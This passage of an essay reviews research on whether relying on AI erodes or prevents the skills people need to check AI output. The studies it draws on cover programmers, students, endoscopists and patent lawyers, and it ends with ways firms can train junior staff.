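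### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely controls the plant by hand gets worse at it, and she needs more skill than before because she has to take over when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

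Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of the time could supervise the machines because they had done the work before it was automated, and that later operators would not have that experience. Riva and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deskilling, which is losing an ability, and "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire it.

Suppose the dairy manager has written recall notices for 15 years. After three years of approving AI drafts, she might no longer spot when one fails to tell shops what to do with returned pots. This would be deskilling, and some practice might restore the habit. Her new assistant would be a case of never-skilling, since he has never written a notice and doesn't know that shops need this information. He would have to learn it from the beginning.

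An editor of AI drafts still practises checking, perhaps more than before, whereas a plant operator who only watches a machine gets no practice at controlling it. But the editor loses practice at writing. How much her checking suffers depends on how much it relies on knowledge that people gain by writing, and on whether she ever finds out which errors she missed.

### Learning an unfamiliar task with AI

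Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI interferes with learning the skills needed to supervise it. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults, reading code and the library's main ideas.

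The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% reduction. The gap was largest for finding faults, the skill closest to checking. The AI group was not clearly faster, because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

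Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
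| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

Developers who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI. But each pattern of use describes only a few developers, and they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the library to begin with.

The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment is about learning new things rather than programming in general (InfoQ, 2026). He is right, so the result is evidence of never-skilling (failing to gain a skill) rather than deskilling (losing one). It still matters to experienced workers, because more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as possible, which resembles working to a deadline, but people might use AI differently when their aim is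 to learn.

High-school students showed a similar pattern. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students, some of whom practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot. Riva and colleagues report that the chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but that these students scored 17% lower than the control group in a later exam without it. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, largely avoided this loss. Teachers had also supplied that version with correct solutions and common mistakes, so its greater accuracy may partly explain the result.

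The exam came soon after the practice, so it couldn't show whether the setback would last, and a temporary one would matter less. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people trained at a game and could ask AI for help whenever they wanted. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they learned less and that the gap persisted for weeks after training ended. Students said in interviews that they knew the help would harm their learning but used it anyway in difficult positions.

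AI can also help people learn. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 university students, mostly engineers, to spend three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use textbooks, videos, classmates or anything else except a language model. In the final exam, with one page of notes allowed, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

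Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. The experiment understates ChatGPT's benefit if the weaker students left the group without it, because their departure raised that group's average, and overstates the benefit if the stronger ones left.

This result probably differs from Shen and Tamkin's because of the assignment. The developers had to produce code, so they could leave the work to AI and skip the learning, whereas the students' whole assignment was to learn. Students who were better at questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers gained more from it. Among beginners using ChatGPT, those who received a map of the main ideas averaged 45%, compared with 38% for those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

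Other experiments with students also show that AI can teach. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), students used ordinary generative AI to learn an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it. Their unaided test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the gain lasted at least a week.

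### Losing a skill already learned

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the bowel. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but made it available only on some days, as Scientific American explains. Before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of those done without AI.

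These figures come from 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points for the true fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients at different times. They did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for three months, and they had no group of doctors who never used it.

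The clinics had also become much busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the three months after the system arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. AI systems of this kind usually increase detection, so this suggests that something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The doctors might also have become less careful with the camera, and AI can't flag a growth that never appears on the screen.

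The study is therefore a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI weakened the doctors' skill. The doctors were also spotting shapes in a moving picture, whereas an editor looking for a gap in an argument relies more on knowledge of the subject, which may fade more slowly.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a much faster effect. They had 1,222 people do short arithmetic and reading tasks, some with an AI assistant that was taken away after about ten minutes. The people who lost the assistant then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it. The effect was stronger among people who had asked it for answers rather than hints.

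Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the people who lost the assistant had probably become less willing to make an effort, or were annoyed that it was gone. The experiment doesn't show how long this lasted.

In another experiment, described in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), people could withhold judgment when they were unsure of an answer. Without AI they did so 35% of the time, but when AI advice appeared automatically they did so only 1% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy made those with AI more cautious, but still much less cautious than people without it. The researchers conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their judgment, not their ability.

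For an employer, a reviewer who has stopped trying misses the same errors as one who has lost the skill, but the remedies differ. Better incentives may help a reviewer who still knows how to check, but they won't help one who never learned.

### Why writing may differ from arithmetic

People had similar worries about pocket calculators, and most of the evidence was reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained use seemed to hinder those skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, even when pupils were tested without calculators.

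Those pupils usually had teachers who still taught them arithmetic, while a junior consultant with a deadline may have nobody making sure that she learns. The pupils also had to decide what to calculate. Before they could use a calculator to divide 4,800 by 12, they had to work out that the problem called for division.

A language model can both set the goals of a text and choose its words. If the dairy manager asks for a recall notice, the draft already reflects decisions about what customers most need to know, what to leave out and how worried they should be. If she had written it herself, she would have had to make those decisions, and she might have discovered that she didn't know whether customers could get a refund without a receipt. Writers often work out what they think by writing. When AI composes the text, a writer may lose practice at both skills, and she may judge the draft by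 the goals it already contains.

Limited evidence from essay writing supports this argument. In an experiment with 117 university students described by Riva and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' essays, but those who used it learned no more about the subject than students who had other kinds of help or none. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who used AI to explain ideas had larger gains a week later than those who used it to write. The students chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that letting AI write reduced their learning. Neither experiment tested whether students became worse at checking a text.

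The management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum make a broader version of this argument in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2022). They contrast calculation, which machines do well, with judgment, which also draws on imagination, empathy and a sense of what matters. They worry that managers who substitute calculation for judgment will lose the habit of judging. Judgment in this sense resembles the old idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, which people develop by making decisions and living with the results.

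The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how quickly managers would lose this ability or how much AI use it would take. It also suggests that AI should do little harm when a manager has it collect the facts or argue against her plan, because she still has to weigh the considerations herself. She may get more practice if the AI raises objections that her staff would have kept to themselves. She gets less practice if she asks it what to do and then approves the answer.

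### Tests of writers, consultants and lawyers without AI

Few experiments have taken the AI tool away from the kinds of workers covered by most of the productivity research. Shen and Tamkin mention one by Wu and colleagues, in which people used generative AI for everyday writing such as a performance review or a welcome email. The AI improved their work, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone.

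In a BCG experiment separate from the one with the shoes and the clothing company, Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI for data-science tasks. They call the AI an "exoskeleton" because these consultants, too, could do more while they had it but kept none of the extra ability afterwards. Someone who can produce a statistical model only with AI is poorly placed to notice that the model is wrong. The consultants weren't deskilled, though, because they had few data-science skills to lose.

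Support agents, by contrast, kept some of their speed during outages, though nobody measured whether they could spot a bad suggestion.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of checking, an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms. A patent application describes an invention and defines what the patent protects, so one careless word can narrow the client's rights. The researchers randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive an AI writing tool from Google for three months, while the other 43 worked without it.

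*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that lawyers with the AI tool wrote better drafts, with a gain of 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The gain was larger for lawyers with less than seven years' experience.

After 90 days, every lawyer also had to correct a draft full of errors without AI. They marked up the text and listed its strengths and weaknesses, according to Park's (2026) detailed summary in Korean, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Two patent attorneys graded each review without knowing who had used the AI tool earlier. Senior lawyers who had used it scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among juniors, the two groups did not differ on average.

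Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, that AI evens out performance but widens differences in skill, because only people who already understood the work could learn more from it. This is plausible because a senior lawyer who notices that an AI draft overstates a claim can work out why the wording is wrong, and so practises reviewing with each draft. A junior lawyer may not notice the error and so may not learn from it.

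The evidence that juniors learned less is weak, however. Only 91 lawyers completed the review, and just 24 of them were juniors, 17 with the tool and 7 without. If scores vary equally in both groups, the margin of error for juniors is about

1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.88 standard deviations

The tool could therefore have helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or harmed them considerably. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that juniors with the tool had more strong scores and more low ones, but with 17 people this could easily be chance.

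The seniors' result has other possible explanations too. AI had generated the flawed draft, so lawyers with three months' experience of AI text may have recognised its typical faults. That would make them better at checking AI text, but not necessarily at checking a colleague's work. The lawyers also had four hours in total for a new draft and the review, so those with AI may have finished the draft sooner and had more time for the review.

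Google ran and paid for the study, employs all of Autor's co-authors and is a client of the law firms. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and about the same share of lawyers dropped out of each group. Despite its limits, the study is evidence that using AI for three months does not necessarily make professionals worse at checking it.

Studies of writers, consultants and support agents have found that some gains from AI disappear when the tool is taken away and others remain. They haven't shown that these workers become worse at catching errors than they were before they used AI. The prediction that they will is based on studies of programmers, pupils and doctors, whose skills differ from theirs, and mostly on tests that lasted minutes or months rather than years.

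### Training the people who will do the checking

Junior professionals have traditionally learned by doing the simpler parts of the work. A new consultant cleans data and drafts slides, a senior colleague corrects the work, and after some years the consultant can correct other people's. If AI does the simpler parts, the firm saves money now but may later have too few people who can tell whether the AI is right.

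*The Capability Transfer* explains why sensible choices could lead to this result. Suppose AI gets 95 out of 100 recall notices right and the dairy manager's assistant gets 70 right. For any one notice, he is better off using the AI's version. But if he does so every time, he never gets the practice that might have taught him to find the errors in the other five.

The practice would not have to take much time. If he writes 200 notices a year, and each takes an hour alone but 15 minutes with AI, then writing them all himself takes an extra 150 hours, while writing one in ten himself adds only 15. The dairy may still not pay for those hours, because the benefit comes years later and he may be working for someone else by then.

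Juniors may also learn less from senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, reports that in 12 of 13 accounts, routine questions no longer reached senior staff because AI answered them. Juniors still asked about business rules and major design decisions. This could improve mentoring by giving senior staff more time for questions that need their judgment. But a senior who never hears the simple questions may not discover what a junior has misunderstood. Most participants also said they learned less deeply with AI, but these are impressions, and participants can't know how well they would have learned without AI.

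Some researchers fear a wider loss. Brookings has published an argument that AI could remove the conditions in which a whole generation builds expertise. In a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), as described by Riva and colleagues, accurate AI advice makes people put less effort into learning, until the general knowledge that everyone relies on begins to shrink. The model shows that this could happen under certain conditions, but nobody has observed it in an organisation.

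Future experts may not need all of today's skills. Few editors now need to know how to set metal type, and a lawyer may not need to write routine clauses from memory if AI writes them reliably. But it is hard to know which parts of junior work teach judgment. Deciding what belongs in a summary may teach much more of it than correcting punctuation does, even though AI can now do both.

Firms that want juniors to learn could have them attempt a task before they see the AI's version, or explain a draft before they submit it. Riva and colleagues recommend a first attempt without AI while people are still building a skill, but say this proposal needs testing. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. Experts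 more often divided up the work, directed the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied what it produced.

A firm can't tell from AI-assisted work alone who is learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes this point about competitive programmers. Some use AI alongside practice and others use it in place of practice, but both groups can submit equally good solutions when AI is available. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to two major competitions that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside practice get through the qualifying rounds and those who use it as a replacement don't. The data can't prove this, because Yao inferred how people used AI from their records. An employer could apply the same idea by occasionally having juniors review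 a flawed draft without AI, as the patent lawyers did, and then showing them what they missed.
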